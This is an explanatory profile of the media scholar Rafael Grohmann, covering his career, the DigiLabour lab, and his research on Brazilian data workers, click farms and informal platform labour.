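# Rafael Grohmann: career, main works and views on platform labour and AI

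## From communication studies in Brazil to a post in Toronto

Rafael Grohmann is a Brazilian media scholar who studies work organised by digital platforms, including the low-paid data work behind AI systems. He earned his degrees in Brazil, taught there until 2022, and is now an assistant professor of media studies at the University of Toronto Scarborough. He also leads DigiLabour, a research initiative on work and technology, and has worked on the Brazilian part of Fairwork, an international project that scores platforms on working conditions.

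Platform labour is paid work that a digital platform assigns, prices or monitors. Rebechi and Figaro, in *Centro de Pesquisa em Comunicação e Trabalho (CPCT)*, follow the International Labour Organization in dividing it into two kinds. The first is tied to a place, and includes food delivery, ride-hailing and domestic care. The second is work people can do online from anywhere, such as freelance commissions and the very short tasks that supply data for AI systems. Those tasks are a form of data work, which means collecting, labelling and checking the data that AI systems learn from. Researchers call data work microwork when a platform splits it into small tasks and pays by the piece. Critical platform studies, the field in Grohmann's job title, is research on who owns and governs digital platforms, and who gains or loses by them.

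Grohmann came to platform labour and AI fairly late. For most of the 2010s he wrote about freelance journalists and about social class in the media, and his later views on platforms draw heavily on both.

### Communication and work at São Paulo

Grohmann earned his first degree, in social sciences, from the Federal University of Juiz de Fora in 2009. He then studied communication at the University of São Paulo, where he finished a master's in 2012 and a doctorate in 2016. These dates come from his University of Toronto Scarborough staff profile, *Rafael Grohmann*. Roseli Figaro supervised his master's, and he joined the Communication and Work Research Centre, which she had founded at São Paulo in 2004.

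The centre's approach goes back to Figaro's 1999 doctoral thesis, for which she surveyed and interviewed metalworkers at a Mercedes-Benz plant in the industrial belt around São Paulo. She wanted to know what they made of the media they followed, and she treated their working lives as a large part of the answer. Rebechi and Figaro argue that communication and work are inseparable, because nobody can work without ideas, signs and dealings with other people. They combine this view with ergology, a French school of thought about work associated with the philosopher Yves Schwartz. Ergologists start from the observation that every job comes with rules set in advance and that no worker follows them exactly. People adjust the rules as they work, drawing on their own values and on what the situation allows. The person doing the work and whoever directs it therefore both manage it, and both rely on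 communication, such as an employer's instructions or workers' talk among themselves.

For his master's dissertation, *Os discursos dos jornalistas freelancers sobre o trabalho*, Grohmann (2012) studied how freelance journalists in the city of São Paulo talked about their work, using a questionnaire, in-depth interviews and a focus group. Across all three, the freelancers had to some degree adapted to the "new spirit of capitalism", a phrase from the French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Ève Chiapello for a management culture that prizes flexibility and moving from project to project. Except for the politically engaged ones, they talked as individuals and seldom raised collective concerns. The dissertation also included a reception study, which examines what audiences make of the media, and the journalists spoke most openly in this part. Talking about other people's work led them to confront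 their own and reveal its strains.

The dissertation contributed to the centre's larger study of São Paulo journalists. According to *Atividade de comunicação e trabalho dos jornalistas*, the team found its freelancers in 2010 through freelancers' own contact networks, so this sample can't show what share of the city's freelancers think this way. But people in such networks might be more willing than most to speak of shared problems, which makes their silence, if anything, more significant.

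People who talk in individualist terms may also still work together. In *Os laços colaborativos e as relações de comunicação no mundo do trabalho*, Grohmann and Lelo (2013) looked for collaborative ties among São Paulo's freelancers, using ergology's idea of loose groupings that form around a task regardless of the organisation chart. Helping a colleague with a commission is not yet the same as making a common demand, and Grohmann would later raise much the same problem about couriers and data workers.

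### Class as position and class as conflict

For his doctorate, Grohmann turned from studying workers to studying researchers, and examined what communication scholars meant by the word "class". Brazilians had spent the early 2010s arguing over a "new middle class", a label the economist Marcelo Neri introduced in 2008 for people whose incomes had risen. Journalists and politicians adopted the label, and two popular telenovelas of 2012 helped spread it. In *O potencial teórico do conceito de midiatização*, Grohmann and Mauro (2015) sided with critics such as the economist Marcio Pochmann, who held that these people were still working class and had only gained new power to consume.

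In *History of struggle*, Grohmann (2018) distinguished two long-standing views of class. Followers of Max Weber focus mainly on stratification, or where people stand by income and occupation. Marxists see class as a relation between groups, above all in production, so they can't describe it without discussing exploitation and conflict. A Weberian researcher can therefore sort interviewees by occupation and compare their answers, while a Marxist has to show what one group does to another.

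In *Does Social Class Still Matter For Reception?*, Grohmann (2017) describes how he built his corpus. He searched the digital libraries of every graduate programme in communication in Brazil (there were 46 by the end of 2014) for theses and dissertations from 2010 to 2014 with "class" or "classes" in the title, keywords or abstract. He found 42 and added 48 papers from three national conferences. In *Signos de classe*, Grohmann (2018) concludes that most of these studies treated class as a stratum rather than a relation and left out the clashes between classes. More than half of the studies (27 conference papers and 22 theses and dissertations) approached class through language or media discourse. Many of these used the term "representation", but few discussed what it meant.

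In the 2017 article, Grohmann illustrated this complaint by reviewing the 16 theses and dissertations that dealt with audiences. One study of a midday television news programme in Rio Grande do Sul treated the middle class as an "economic stratum", a band on the A-to-E scale of socio-economic levels, and in effect as a target audience. Another, on the teen serial *Malhação*, found that the characters never used the word "class" about their own relations and that inequalities between them came across as mere differences. Grohmann was more positive about a study of rural youths in social movements, which gave an empirical view of class struggle in communication even if it didn't develop the concept. He also counted citations and found that, of the dozen most-cited authors in the 16 works, only the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu had worked on the concept of class, which suggests that these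 researchers had read far more about audiences than about class.

Grohmann's verdict is more open to dispute than his counts, because it rests on his own reading of each study and on a Marxist premise. A Weberian could reply that treating class as a position suits some questions, and that calling this neglect assumes the conclusion. Searching for the word "class" also misses research on labour, poverty or inequality that doesn't use the word, and that research may have addressed conflict. An older objection is that class is too sociological a concept and reveals nothing specific to communication. In response, Grohmann draws on the French theorist Dominique Wolton, who considers a communication theory sterile if it ignores society.

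The field's history partly supported him too. Conflict was near its centre in the 1970s, and Armand Mattelart and Seth Siegelaub called their 1979 anthology *Communication and Class Struggle*. By Grohmann's account, cultural studies scholars in the following decades treated class as the last item in a growing list of identities and wrote more about difference than about inequality. He clearly preferred Mattelart's emphasis on conflict, but he also wanted to recognise that people can answer back. He thought *How to Read Donald Duck*, the 1971 attack on Disney comics by Mattelart and Ariel Dorfman, treated people as enslaved by ideology and unable to act. He credited the British researcher David Morley for working with actual viewers, though he considered Morley's idea of class Weberian.

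Grohmann proposed studying "signs of class". Following the Russian language theorists Mikhail Bakhtin and Valentin Voloshinov, he treated words and images as places where classes fight over meaning. A reality show that sets contestants against each other disguises class conflict as a quarrel between personalities, and he saw that disguise as a move in the conflict. The same struggle goes on in company meetings and WhatsApp groups. To show that signs can also make money, he drew on the British scholars Helen Wood and Beverley Skeggs, who argue that television producers extract value from ordinary people's performances.

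A good part of this also applies to platforms. A survey that records a courier's low income describes a stratum, whereas researchers in critical platform studies examine the relation by asking who sets the courier's pay and who keeps the data from each delivery. Rebechi and Figaro describe the centre making a similar move: platforms can't run without communication, and their owners capture data that workers produce as they work. Later research also covers workers similar to the freelancers. *Rafael Grohmann*, an earlier profile at the University of Toronto's Faculty of Information, describes research that connects old forms of informal work (work without a contract, labour rights or social protection, long common in Latin America) with "new" platform mechanisms, and especially examines how workers organise and resist. When Grohmann (2021) wrote in *Digital Labor* about the platformisation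 of labour, the spread of platform control to more kinds of work, he used the subtitle "the organizing role of communication", which recognisably draws on Figaro's vocabulary. Television audiences have more or less dropped out of his work, and none of the publications on his Scarborough profile is about them.

### Unisinos and Toronto

While writing his thesis, Grohmann taught journalism at FIAM-FAAM and Faculdade Cásper Líbero in São Paulo. By 2017 he was also lecturing at the University of São Paulo. According to the author notes in his 2018 articles, he had a contract post there, was part of Cásper Líbero's graduate programme and had a research stay at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro.

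He next became an assistant professor of communication at Unisinos, a Jesuit university in the south of Brazil. Grohmann, Roxo and Marques (2019), an article on how journalists outside the big media companies describe their work, still lists him at Rio de Janeiro. The graduate programme's course catalogue for the second semester of 2020 (Unisinos, 2020) lists him among the four professors of a doctoral seminar. He therefore moved between 2019 and the middle of 2020, or perhaps a little earlier, since an author's printed affiliation often lags behind a change of job.

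The Toronto post came up the following year. *Assistant Professor* (2021), a University of Toronto job advertisement dated 19 October, invited applications for a tenure-stream position at Scarborough in "Critical Platform and/or Critical Data Studies", expected to start on 1 July 2022 or shortly afterwards. Candidates had to work on at least one of platform governance, platform economics, digital infrastructures, algorithmic bias and fairness, and decolonising digital methods. The department especially welcomed several kinds of expertise, including media studies in the Global South, and the post carried a graduate appointment at the Faculty of Information. Grohmann's position matches the advertisement in field, campus and cross-appointment. The post was a good fit for someone who had spent years on labour and class in Brazil, although labour was not among the listed areas.

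On 21 July 2022, three weeks after the advertised start date of the Toronto job, news broke that Unisinos was closing 12 of its graduate programmes, including communication. The communication programme had run since 1994 and held a grade of 6 from CAPES, the federal agency that evaluates graduate courses, which put it in the agency's international band. Two days after the news, the Fórum de Programas de Pós-Graduação em Comunicação do Estado de São Paulo, which represents São Paulo's graduate programmes in communication, issued a *Nota Pública* protesting that the decision had been made summarily and asking the university to reverse it. The protest does not mention Grohmann and gives no ground for linking his departure to the closures. Applications for the Toronto job had closed on 1 December 2021, more than seven months before the news.

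Since the move, Grohmann has held an open fellowship at the Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for research on the digital society, in its group on working with AI. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Dr. Rafael Grohmann* describes his project there as a study of how workers in technology and delivery cooperatives in Brazil and Argentina learn to govern data. He then held a faculty fellowship at the University of Toronto's Queer and Trans Research Lab in 2024–25. The University of Toronto's *Rafael Grohmann*, a later profile, lists him as a research associate of the Oxford Internet Institute, a senior fellow of Massey College, a faculty affiliate of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, and the founding editor of the journal *Platforms & Society*. Intercom, Brazil's national association of communication researchers, has given him its Emerging Leadership Award.

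## DigiLabour, collaborators and publishing in two languages

Grohmann thinks that research on technology and work should start from Latin American experience and reach people outside universities. When Luís Eduardo Gomes (2019) interviewed him for the news site Sul21 in December 2019, Grohmann began by warning that the prescriptions of gurus and futurologists don't apply to Brazil.

Grohmann (2025) sets out the view most fully in *Labor-atories of Digital Economies*. He objects to scholars who treat Latin America as a place to collect data or test theories from elsewhere, and calls the region a "producer of critical knowledge". When he first studied platforms in Brazil, he thought the idea of a "gig economy" fitted the country poorly, because working-class Brazilians had long earned their living mainly from gigs. Conversations with researchers from China, India and South Africa convinced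 him that Brazil was not the unusual case. The term was based on the experience of a handful of countries with welfare states, and he writes that "they are the exception, not us", because short-term work was new only to them.

The title joins "labour" to "laboratory". Grohmann argues that companies and governments test new ways of controlling workers in Latin America, while workers there test ways of organising and building their own technology. His examples include the neoliberal policies of Pinochet's Chile, which later spread around the world, and Brazil's free software movement.

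The gig economy example is a good argument against treating Europe and North America as the norm. It gives less support to Grohmann's further claim that Latin American frameworks apply to scholarship anywhere. He faults Northern theorists for assuming the same of their own ideas, so a Brazilian concept presumably also has to be tested case by case in Berlin or Jakarta. His call to theorise "from and with" Latin America is more modest and easier to defend.

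### From newsletter to research lab

DigiLabour started in 2019 as a newsletter that Grohmann created and edited. At Unisinos it also became a research lab, with a website that published interviews and op-eds. In *Send op-eds to DigiLabour*, a call sent to an international mailing list for internet researchers, Grohmann invited proposals in any format. Although the lab was in Brazil, it would publish every op-ed first in English and then translate it into Portuguese "as soon as possible".

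In August 2020 DigiLabour published an interview with three members of the Fairwork team at Oxford. Grohmann, the lab's coordinator, translated it into Portuguese, and Fairwork (2020) then posted the English version.

DigiLabour (2024) announced the newsletter's return after a break and reported that it had more than 3,000 subscribers between 2019 and 2022. It now comes out in English every two weeks from Toronto and is meant to connect researchers, workers and policymakers in different countries. The switch to English probably suits researchers and policymakers abroad better than a courier in São Paulo. The subscriber count doesn't show how many workers read the newsletter in either language.

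Other DigiLabour projects have continued to publish in Portuguese. Grohmann worked on a primer on digital sovereignty, or who controls a country's or community's technology, with the technology sector of Brazil's Homeless Workers' Movement (MTST), which campaigns for housing. The primer is available in English and Portuguese. Grohmann (2025), in *Comic Book, Other Tech Worlds Are Possible*, announced a comic with the same movement in English, Spanish and Portuguese. DigiLabour's *Comic Book Other Tech Worlds Are Possible* introduces the main character, Carolina, who lives in a housing occupation and finds that technology changes her life. DigiLabour made a second volume with Argentina's federation of technology cooperatives. The primer and comics are the clearest cases of writing for people outside universities, and the groups portrayed helped to produce them.

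DigiLabour lists its values as "knowledge mobilization", policy and community-oriented research, impact and internationalisation. Knowledge mobilisation, a term common in Canadian universities, means getting research to people who can use it. The lab studies how platforms, data and AI affect work, especially in delivery, media, culture and technology, and how workers build their own associations, cooperatives and technologies. Four of the five affiliated researchers hold master's degrees from Unisinos and the fifth studied journalism there, so the lab kept part of its Brazilian network after the move. In 2023–24 DigiLabour hosted three visiting graduate students in Toronto, all from Brazil.

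### The collaborators

DigiLabour's two affiliated professors are Roseli Figaro, Grohmann's former supervisor, and Julice Salvagni. Figaro studies journalists and other media workers in particular. Salvagni teaches management at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul and studies gender, platform labour and platform cooperatives. They wrote *Lula government and platform labor in Brazil* (2022) with Grohmann and three others for Fairwork's website. The article connects the growth of platforms to the weakening of labour law, including the 2017 labour reform.

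Ludmila Abílio studied women who resell cosmetics before turning to "uberisation", a common Brazilian word for platformisation. She sees it as platforms appropriating the ways people on the world's margins already got by. She and Grohmann wrote a 2022 article with four others on Brazilian workers' experiences of platform scams. Willian Fernandes Araújo, a researcher at the University of Santa Cruz do Sul, worked with Grohmann on data workers at Appen and Lionbridge, and Adriana Amaral co-wrote Grohmann's study of click farms in Brazil and Colombia.

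Grohmann has written with Alexandre Costa Barbosa about platform cooperatives and digital sovereignty. They argue that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon sell "sovereignty as a service," offering governments and companies local cloud infrastructure while keeping ownership and control of it.

In 2020, Grohmann edited a special issue of the Brazilian journal *Contracampo* with Jack Qiu, who wrote *Goodbye iSlave* and was then at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Their editorial, *Contextualizing Platform Labor*, begins by separating two meanings of "digital labour". The narrow one is platform labour, and the broad one covers every job in the chain behind digital technology, from mining minerals in eastern Congo to designing products in Silicon Valley.

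They then argue that communication scholars should care because platforms are both means of production and means of communication, a view that draws on the Welsh critic Raymond Williams. A company can design an app so that customers reach workers easily but workers have trouble reaching each other, which makes it harder for them to organise. This is a new use of Figaro's argument that there is no work without communication.

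The rest of the editorial is about the Global South. Grohmann and Qiu argue that researchers often wrongly assume it follows Northern patterns. In much of the South, platform labour exists alongside a long history of informal work, which in Vietnam, for instance, accounts for 79 percent of the workforce. People there had ways of coping with insecurity long before smartphones, through families, unions and cooperatives, and platform workers can draw on them. Inequality within the South is also growing, and Chinese technology companies now invest in Latin America and Africa much as American ones do. Labour movements in the South can also draw on anti-colonial struggles, though anti-imperialism can turn into nationalism or a defence of authoritarian rule.

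As an example of that danger, Grohmann and Qiu write that app drivers in Brazil tended to support Jair Bolsonaro, then the president. They present this as common observation and cite no survey, so it is better read as a hypothesis. Their practical conclusion, which doesn't depend on this claim, is that copying a Californian law or a European cooperative model won't be enough because conditions differ from place to place.

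### Two books and a journal

*Os laboratórios do trabalho digital* ("The laboratories of digital labour") (Grohmann, 2021) collects 38 interviews with 40 people. Boitempo, a São Paulo publisher, released it in June 2021 in its series on the world of work. Part of the funding was money that labour prosecutors had recovered from companies that broke settlement agreements. The book's five parts cover how digital labour is organised; the stories people tell about it; AI; data and inequality; and workers' organisation and alternative platforms.

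Figaro, Abílio and the sociologist Ricardo Antunes are among the Brazilians in the book, but most of the interviewees work in Europe or North America. This is a little surprising, since Grohmann wants theory to start from Latin America. The book mainly brought foreign research to Brazilian readers, though Grohmann chose the questions and wrote the introduction, in which he calls platform labour a "laboratory of class struggle".

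In an interview with the British researcher Ursula Huws, Grohmann asked what goes wrong when the left romanticises platform workers' organising. She answered that couriers meet in public and can recognise each other by their bags, which gives them an advantage over cleaners in private houses or people doing online tasks alone at home. Even strong courier unions, she said, might produce only an organised elite unless politicians extended labour rights to everyone. Huws also partly supported Grohmann's point about place. She said platforms tend to worsen conditions in formal jobs in rich countries, but in sectors with long-standing informal work they can look like progress at first, with higher pay and some autonomy. But she thought platforms eventually make work more and more alike around the world, which is harder to reconcile with his emphasis on difference.

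Grohmann, in *SAGE Handbook of Digital Labour is out!*, announced a much larger book in English. He is one of its four editors, with Ergin Bulut, Julie Yujie Chen and Kylie Jarrett. The four wrote the introduction, conclusion and section introductions together, and he has no separate chapter. Booksellers date the hardback to 19 December 2025. Its 44 chapters include Figaro and Claudia Nonato on Brazilian journalists, DigiLabour's Fabricio Barili on workplace surveillance and Kenzo Soares Seto on Brazilian technology workers. Here Latin American researchers appear in a general reference work, beside colleagues writing about Nigeria, China and Europe. (Qiu co-edited a different book with a nearly identical title, *The Handbook of Digital Labor*, for Wiley-Blackwell.)

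The journal *Platforms & Society* has a similar purpose. University of Toronto Mississauga's *Julie Chen is the Editor of a New Journal* names the founding editors as Chen, Grohmann, Niels van Doorn of the University of Amsterdam, Andrea Pollio of Turin Polytechnic and Cheryll Soriano of De La Salle University in the Philippines. They wanted to bring together research on platforms scattered across disciplines, and to publish work on alternatives such as worker-owned platforms. They also promised to treat theories from the South and the North equally. The journal is open access, and the editors waive fees for authors whose institutions can't pay.

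*Platforms & Society, Articles published in 2025* (2025) lists about 60 pieces from the journal's first full year, all with English titles. Three titles mention Brazil, Chile or Latin America, and considerably more mention China, India, Japan or African countries. Titles are a crude measure, and Latin American scholars also write about general topics, but the journal seems to have broadened the field more towards Asia and Africa than towards the region Grohmann writes about.

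### One study, two texts

In 2021, Grohmann and Araújo published their research in both languages on Appen and Lionbridge, two companies that hire data workers worldwide. They had observed workers' Facebook and WhatsApp groups, interviewed 16 workers and sent questionnaires to 15 more.

Grohmann and Araújo (2021) wrote *O chão de fábrica (brasileiro) da inteligência artificial* ("The (Brazilian) factory floor of artificial intelligence") for communication researchers. The article came out in *Palabra Clave*, a journal of the Universidad de La Sabana in Colombia, with abstracts in Portuguese, Spanish and English. They start from a gap in their own discipline, where scholars were discussing AI but had paid little attention to the people who produce its data. In their account, communication matters both because workers depend on each other's advice to do the job and because advertising and social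 media companies depend on the workers' data.

Grohmann and Fernandes Araújo (2021) published the English version, *Beyond Mechanical Turk*, as a chapter in *AI for Everyone?*, a University of Westminster Press collection for readers from several disciplines. The new title contrasts the study with work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the American platform that dominated earlier research. In the abstract, which doesn't use the word "communication", they call Latin America a "blindspot" and connect the work to Brazil's long history of informal work.

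The two researchers make nearly the same political claims in both abstracts. They reject the idea that digital labour is the same everywhere and describe a form of colonialism through AI. But they give each audience a different reason to read on. They tell Latin American communication scholars that the discipline has missed something, and international readers that research on AI has missed a region. Both texts are free to read, but they are academic, and neither seems meant mainly for the workers, who had to apply for these jobs in English themselves.

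### What English gains and costs

Publishing in English lets Grohmann reach scholars in the Global North. Since moving to Canada, he has been struck by how little they know of Latin American social thought. His main example in *Labor-atories of Digital Economies* is the Brazilian philosopher Álvaro Vieira Pinto, who wrote more than 700 pages on the concept of technology in the 1970s. Nobody has translated the book into English, and few people outside Brazil know it. Grohmann also argues that the "gig economy" is a local idea mistaken for a general one, and he can reach most of the people who use it by writing in English.

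But in the same article he doubts that translation is enough. Jesús Martín-Barbero's book on how people use media in everyday life came out in English, but the publisher swapped the title and subtitle, which moved his central idea of "mediations" to the subtitle. Grohmann thinks this limited the book's visibility. Writing in English also means following conventions about theory and argument, so scholars have to recast practical and political knowledge in a standard academic form. He draws on Suzina's work on English as a lingua franca and on Albuquerque, who studies the institutions behind the dominance of the English-speaking West. If those institutions are the main problem, better translations can solve only part of it.

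Single words can also be hard to translate. *Viração* is a Brazilian term for moving constantly between formal, informal and sometimes illegal work. Grohmann translates it as "hustling" in the article, but as "turnaround" in his paper for *Digital Labor desde Latin America* (2025), a conference panel. Neither quite captures it, and he keeps the Portuguese word in both texts. The panel's organisers also left *desde* ("from") untranslated in their title.

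Grohmann argues from examples and has no figures on how much more often people read or cite Brazilian research once it is in English. Portuguese is also not always a barrier. *Technological Acceleration and the Precarisation of Work*, an English-language chapter by Da Costa Lopes, Lopes Pinheiro and Pasquier, cites *Os laboratórios do trabalho digital* for the point that platform labour has to be understood within each country's economy. Grohmann and Qiu had made that point in English in 2020, in almost the same words.

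## Data work, click farms and informal work in Brazil

Grohmann argues that AI depends on hidden human labour and that, in Latin America, the platforms organising this labour have built on a much older informal economy. Most of his evidence comes from Brazil, where about 40 percent of workers are in the informal sector. In *Labor-atories of Digital Economies* he writes that platforms "update" existing informal work rather than replacing it or substituting informal jobs for formal ones.

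Researchers can show that AI depends on hidden labour by finding the workers and describing what they do. The claim about informality is harder to establish, because researchers must also know how these people earned a living before the platforms arrived.

### Viração and the laboratory

Grohmann describes those earlier working lives as *viração*, or constant movement between kinds of work. Brazilian sociologists developed the idea in the 2000s, following Francisco de Oliveira, because many people didn't fit into either formal or informal work. Someone might spend a few months as a secretary, cook for a family business and then sell goods from Paraguay, so her classification in a survey would depend on the month.

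Resale is his main example. In the 1990s about a million Brazilian women resold cosmetics and similar products. He regards this as crowd work that existed before platforms. In his October 2025 paper for *Digital Labor desde Latin America*, he follows the career of Fernanda, 55, who started in the 1980s by buying toys and whisky in Paraguay to sell in Brazil. She later sold plated jewellery with her husband, repaired computers and resold sex toys online. During the pandemic she trained in data protection, and since 2023 she has mainly sold AI courses and mentoring to small businesses.

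The story makes viração easy to grasp, but Grohmann chose it as an illustration, so it can't show how many people have careers like this. Fernanda's work is also only loosely relevant to an argument about the labour behind AI, because she teaches people to use AI and doesn't produce data for it.

Grohmann uses the metaphor "laboratory of class struggle" to describe how companies and workers keep responding to each other after a platform arrives. He stresses that workers have much less power in this contest. The metaphor is useful only if researchers find this pattern in practice, as they did in click farms.

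### Brazilians on Appen and Lionbridge

Grohmann and Araújo studied Appen and Lionbridge between February and April 2020. They looked for workers on LinkedIn, where 776 Brazilians listed themselves as working for Appen, more than any other nationality except Americans. They also recruited in the largest Facebook groups for the two companies, which had about 4,000 and 1,000 members. The workers' tasks included rating advertisements, correcting voice assistants' answers, transcribing audio and recording themselves. Most treated the work as a second source of income, and they liked the flexible hours and the pay in dollars.

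Applicants for a project usually had to send a CV in English and pass tests in English on its guidelines. Many didn't know the language well and relied on Google Translate. In the Facebook groups, some workers said this was harmless, while others warned that people would lose their contracts for it. A doctoral student complained that colleagues who used it handed in poor work. If she was right, AI companies were getting worse data than they thought, since the platforms advertised their datasets as the work of qualified professionals.

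Workers also had trouble proving their hours. Appen made them report their own time and then sometimes disputed it. Daiana, a 25-year-old dentistry student, said she occasionally gave in because she might otherwise get nothing. The systems were unreliable. Tarcila, a law student, had to rate 30 advertisements in an app that sometimes showed only 15, and Appen rejected the screenshots she sent as proof. A bug locked another worker out for days, and she then received a warning for not meeting the project's requirements.

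Workers used Facebook and WhatsApp groups to help each other. One man got around a bug by reinstalling a particular version of the Facebook app every day, and he shared the file. Others compared ways to get paid. Brazilian banks could charge up to $25 to receive a transfer, while a service called Husky took 3.5 percent. Grohmann and Araújo call this mixture of help and competition "entrepreneurial solidarities", a term from the researchers Cheryll Soriano and Jason Cabañes.

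Reporters for Intercept Brasil's *The Platform Proletariat* later obtained internal documents in which Appen tells workers not to discuss confidential information outside its own channels. Workers who do so in such groups can lose access to its projects. One worker, Marcia, joined a project in late 2023 for a promised $3.50 an hour. She worked about three hours on an average day but was paid for little more than one. Grohmann and Araújo had heard much the same complaint almost four years earlier.

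Grohmann told Intercept Brasil that data work had led researchers back to 19th-century debates about industrial capitalism. He said a worker who made only the wheels in a car factory still knew that the factory made cars, whereas data workers may have no idea what their work goes into. His interviews support this only in part. Daiana said the companies had told her she was training their algorithms, and Tarcila knew that one of her projects was for Facebook. But most workers in the online groups rarely talked about AI and described their work as rating or correcting things.

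Grohmann and Araújo conclude that this work is part of a "colonialism through AI", in which companies in the North manage a workforce drawn mainly from the South. They document unequal power and bad management convincingly, but they interviewed only Brazilians. Americans on Appen might run into the same bugs and disputed hours, so it is hard to tell how much of this treatment is colonial.

### How a click farm works

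The University of Cambridge funded Grohmann's next study, "The hidden labour of Brazilian women on AI platforms", as part of its Histories of Artificial Intelligence project. In his project description, he wrote that earlier Brazilian research had covered only Amazon Mechanical Turk, found mostly male workers and lacked a gender perspective. He asked what the work was like for women.

The project led to *Plataformas de fazendas de cliques* (Grohmann, Aquino and colleagues, 2022), a study of platforms that pay people to like, follow and comment on social media accounts. Between October 2020 and January 2022, the team observed four Brazilian click farms and related WhatsApp groups, Facebook groups and YouTube channels. They also interviewed workers, but don't report how many in the article.

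Brazilian click farms are websites where people sign up from home, and every task is in Portuguese. In Southeast Asia, click farms often resemble call centres, with many phones running at once. On the Brazilian sites, a client buys a package of followers, likes or comments, and the platform divides the order among its workers and pays them for each action it can verify. Most of the clients Grohmann and his colleagues identified were influencers, and many were personal trainers or CrossFit instructors, though the sample wasn't representative. The researchers call click farms "parasite platforms" because they can't exist without Instagram, TikTok and similar services.

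One of the platforms publicly bans fake accounts and threatens to cancel the earnings from them. But the platforms ask people at sign-up how many accounts they want to use, and explain how to make one that looks real. The account needs a photo of a person, at least 60 followers and at least four posts. One platform also recommends restarting the phone before creating another account and keeping to about 30 actions an hour, so that Instagram is less likely to block the account.

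Workers need many accounts because the pay is so low. One platform paid R$0.01 per action until March 2021, then cut the rate to R$0.006. At the new rate, someone with a single account who kept to 30 actions an hour would earn 18 centavos an hour. Some workers run as many as 200 accounts, and WhatsApp groups have become markets for them. An empty account costs about R$0.70, and one with a biography, 100 followers and five photos costs R$1.50, or the pay for 250 actions. Sellers also offer packs of women's photos and undercut each other's prices, as street vendors might.

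Workers then began buying bots that could run up to 300 accounts, so clients who had paid for real followers got accounts run by software. Click farms responded by making their own bots and telling workers to buy these instead of the ones on WhatsApp. This is the best example of Grohmann's laboratory, because the platforms turned the workers' way of coping with low pay into another product.

Most of the interviewees first heard of click farms from YouTube channels that promised easy extra income, run by people who called themselves digital entrepreneurs or marketing strategists. These YouTubers explain how the tasks work, and some people in the WhatsApp groups sell tutorials and mentoring. YouTubers also helped publicise a strike against the March 2021 pay cut. Some strikers proposed unfollowing every client at once so that clients would complain. The article does not report that the cut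 was reversed.

*Click farm platforms* (Grohmann, Aquino and colleagues, 2022) extended the research to Colombia. It describes the trade in accounts, photos and bots as a new version of the region's old resale markets, and YouTubers as spreading an entrepreneurial ideology along with the training. The working paper *Click farm platforms and informal work in Brazil* (Grohmann, Govari and colleagues, 2022) emphasises that both the customers and the workers are Brazilian, which makes click farms a poor example of companies in the North exploiting workers in the South.

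Click farms are also an awkward example of the labour behind AI. Grohmann and his colleagues acknowledge in the Cambridge-funded study that click farms aren't related to AI in quite the same way as other microwork. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, reply that fake likes still help to train search and recommendation algorithms. This may be true, but those algorithms would presumably work at least as well without fake likes, so click farms are much better evidence about informal work than about whether AI needs it.

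### One worker's routine

Marcela, 31, is the other woman in Grohmann's October 2025 paper. As a teenager she worked in her parents' lunch-box business. She later had a secretarial job for less than a year and then covered for secretaries on holiday. She discovered click farms on YouTube in 2020, when she was unemployed and caring for a child.

She fits the tasks around childcare and housework, using her own phone and one she borrowed from her mother. For each task, she follows or likes a client's account and earns less than one US cent. DigiLabour's *Click farm platforms how they work* puts the rate as low as $0.0012. Instagram blocked several of her accounts, so she learned to make fake ones. She then saw in WhatsApp groups that she could also resell accounts to other workers. She still takes occasional secretarial jobs.

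In posts in the workers' groups, one person reported making R$2 a day by hand with seven accounts, which takes more than 330 actions at the lower rate. Another reported making R$3 with an automatic browser extension. When Instagram blocks an account, the click farm can't check the task and doesn't pay. One interviewee had lost more than R$200 this way, the pay for at least 20,000 actions. Some women spent about 12 hours a day on click-farm work, including making accounts and managing bots, and one said she worked more than she would in a formal job. In *Animated videos on click farm*, Grohmann announced two short films about a worker called Maria who faces similar problems.

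Many workers were nevertheless grateful. One woman posted a photo of her full fridge and thanked God and the platform. Others listed what they had bought, including nappies and electricity. Grohmann and his colleagues rightly take this sense of opportunity seriously, alongside the insecurity. The gratitude is better evidence of how few alternatives these women had than of whether the pay was fair.

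### "Platform scams"

In *Platform scams*, Grohmann, Pereira and colleagues (2022) argue that deception is a basic part of how platforms manage workers. They examine three cases, drawing on online ethnography, workers' videos and interviews, and earlier research. Uber misleads drivers about surge pricing, the higher fares it offers when demand is high. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk fake their identities to get by. Click farms lead workers to deceive others with bots and fake accounts.

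In a blog post about the article, co-authors Guerra and Pereira explain the Uber case through Felipe, a fictional driver based on several real ones. He drives to a surge zone and gets an ordinary fare, or the surge disappears as he arrives. They argue that Uber's system is meant to work this way, because the promise of higher fares keeps drivers on the road. But a price that responds to supply would also fall as drivers arrive. Drivers' accounts can show that they feel cheated, but only Uber's own data could show whether the company designed the system to do this. The evidence in the click-farm case is much stronger, because the platforms give workers written instructions for making fake accounts pass as real.

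### What larger surveys add

Interviews and group chats are good for learning how a click farm pays or what people do when an app locks them out, but a few dozen interviews can't establish what share of data workers are women or how many had informal jobs before.

Moreschi, Pereira and Cozman surveyed 149 Brazilians in June 2019 for *The Brazilian Workers in Amazon Mechanical Turk*. About two thirds were men, and the average age was 29. About 43 percent had no work other than microwork and similar online jobs, and two thirds of those had been without a formal job for more than a year. Almost a third relied on Mechanical Turk at least partly to make ends meet. These findings support Grohmann's view that the work attracts people whom the formal job market has left out, though 29 percent of the sample did have a formal contract. Moreschi and Pereira later co-wrote "Platform scams", so they were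 not entirely independent of his research.

*Microwork in Brazil* (Viana Braz, Tubaro and Casilli, 2023), by a separate team, reports the largest survey, of 477 users of the platform Microworkers who completed the questionnaire as a paid task. Almost two thirds (63.9 percent) were women, and about one third (33.5 percent) had no other paid work. On microwork platforms they earned an average of $1.80 an hour and $112 a month, for about 15.5 hours of paid work a week. Tubaro and colleagues add that almost two in five of the women depended solely on platforms for income, compared with just over one in five of the men.

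Grohmann was right to ask about women, but the proportion of women clearly varies by platform, and neither survey gives a figure for all Brazilian data workers. Tubaro and her colleagues say that statistical representativeness hardly applies, because nobody knows the full population.

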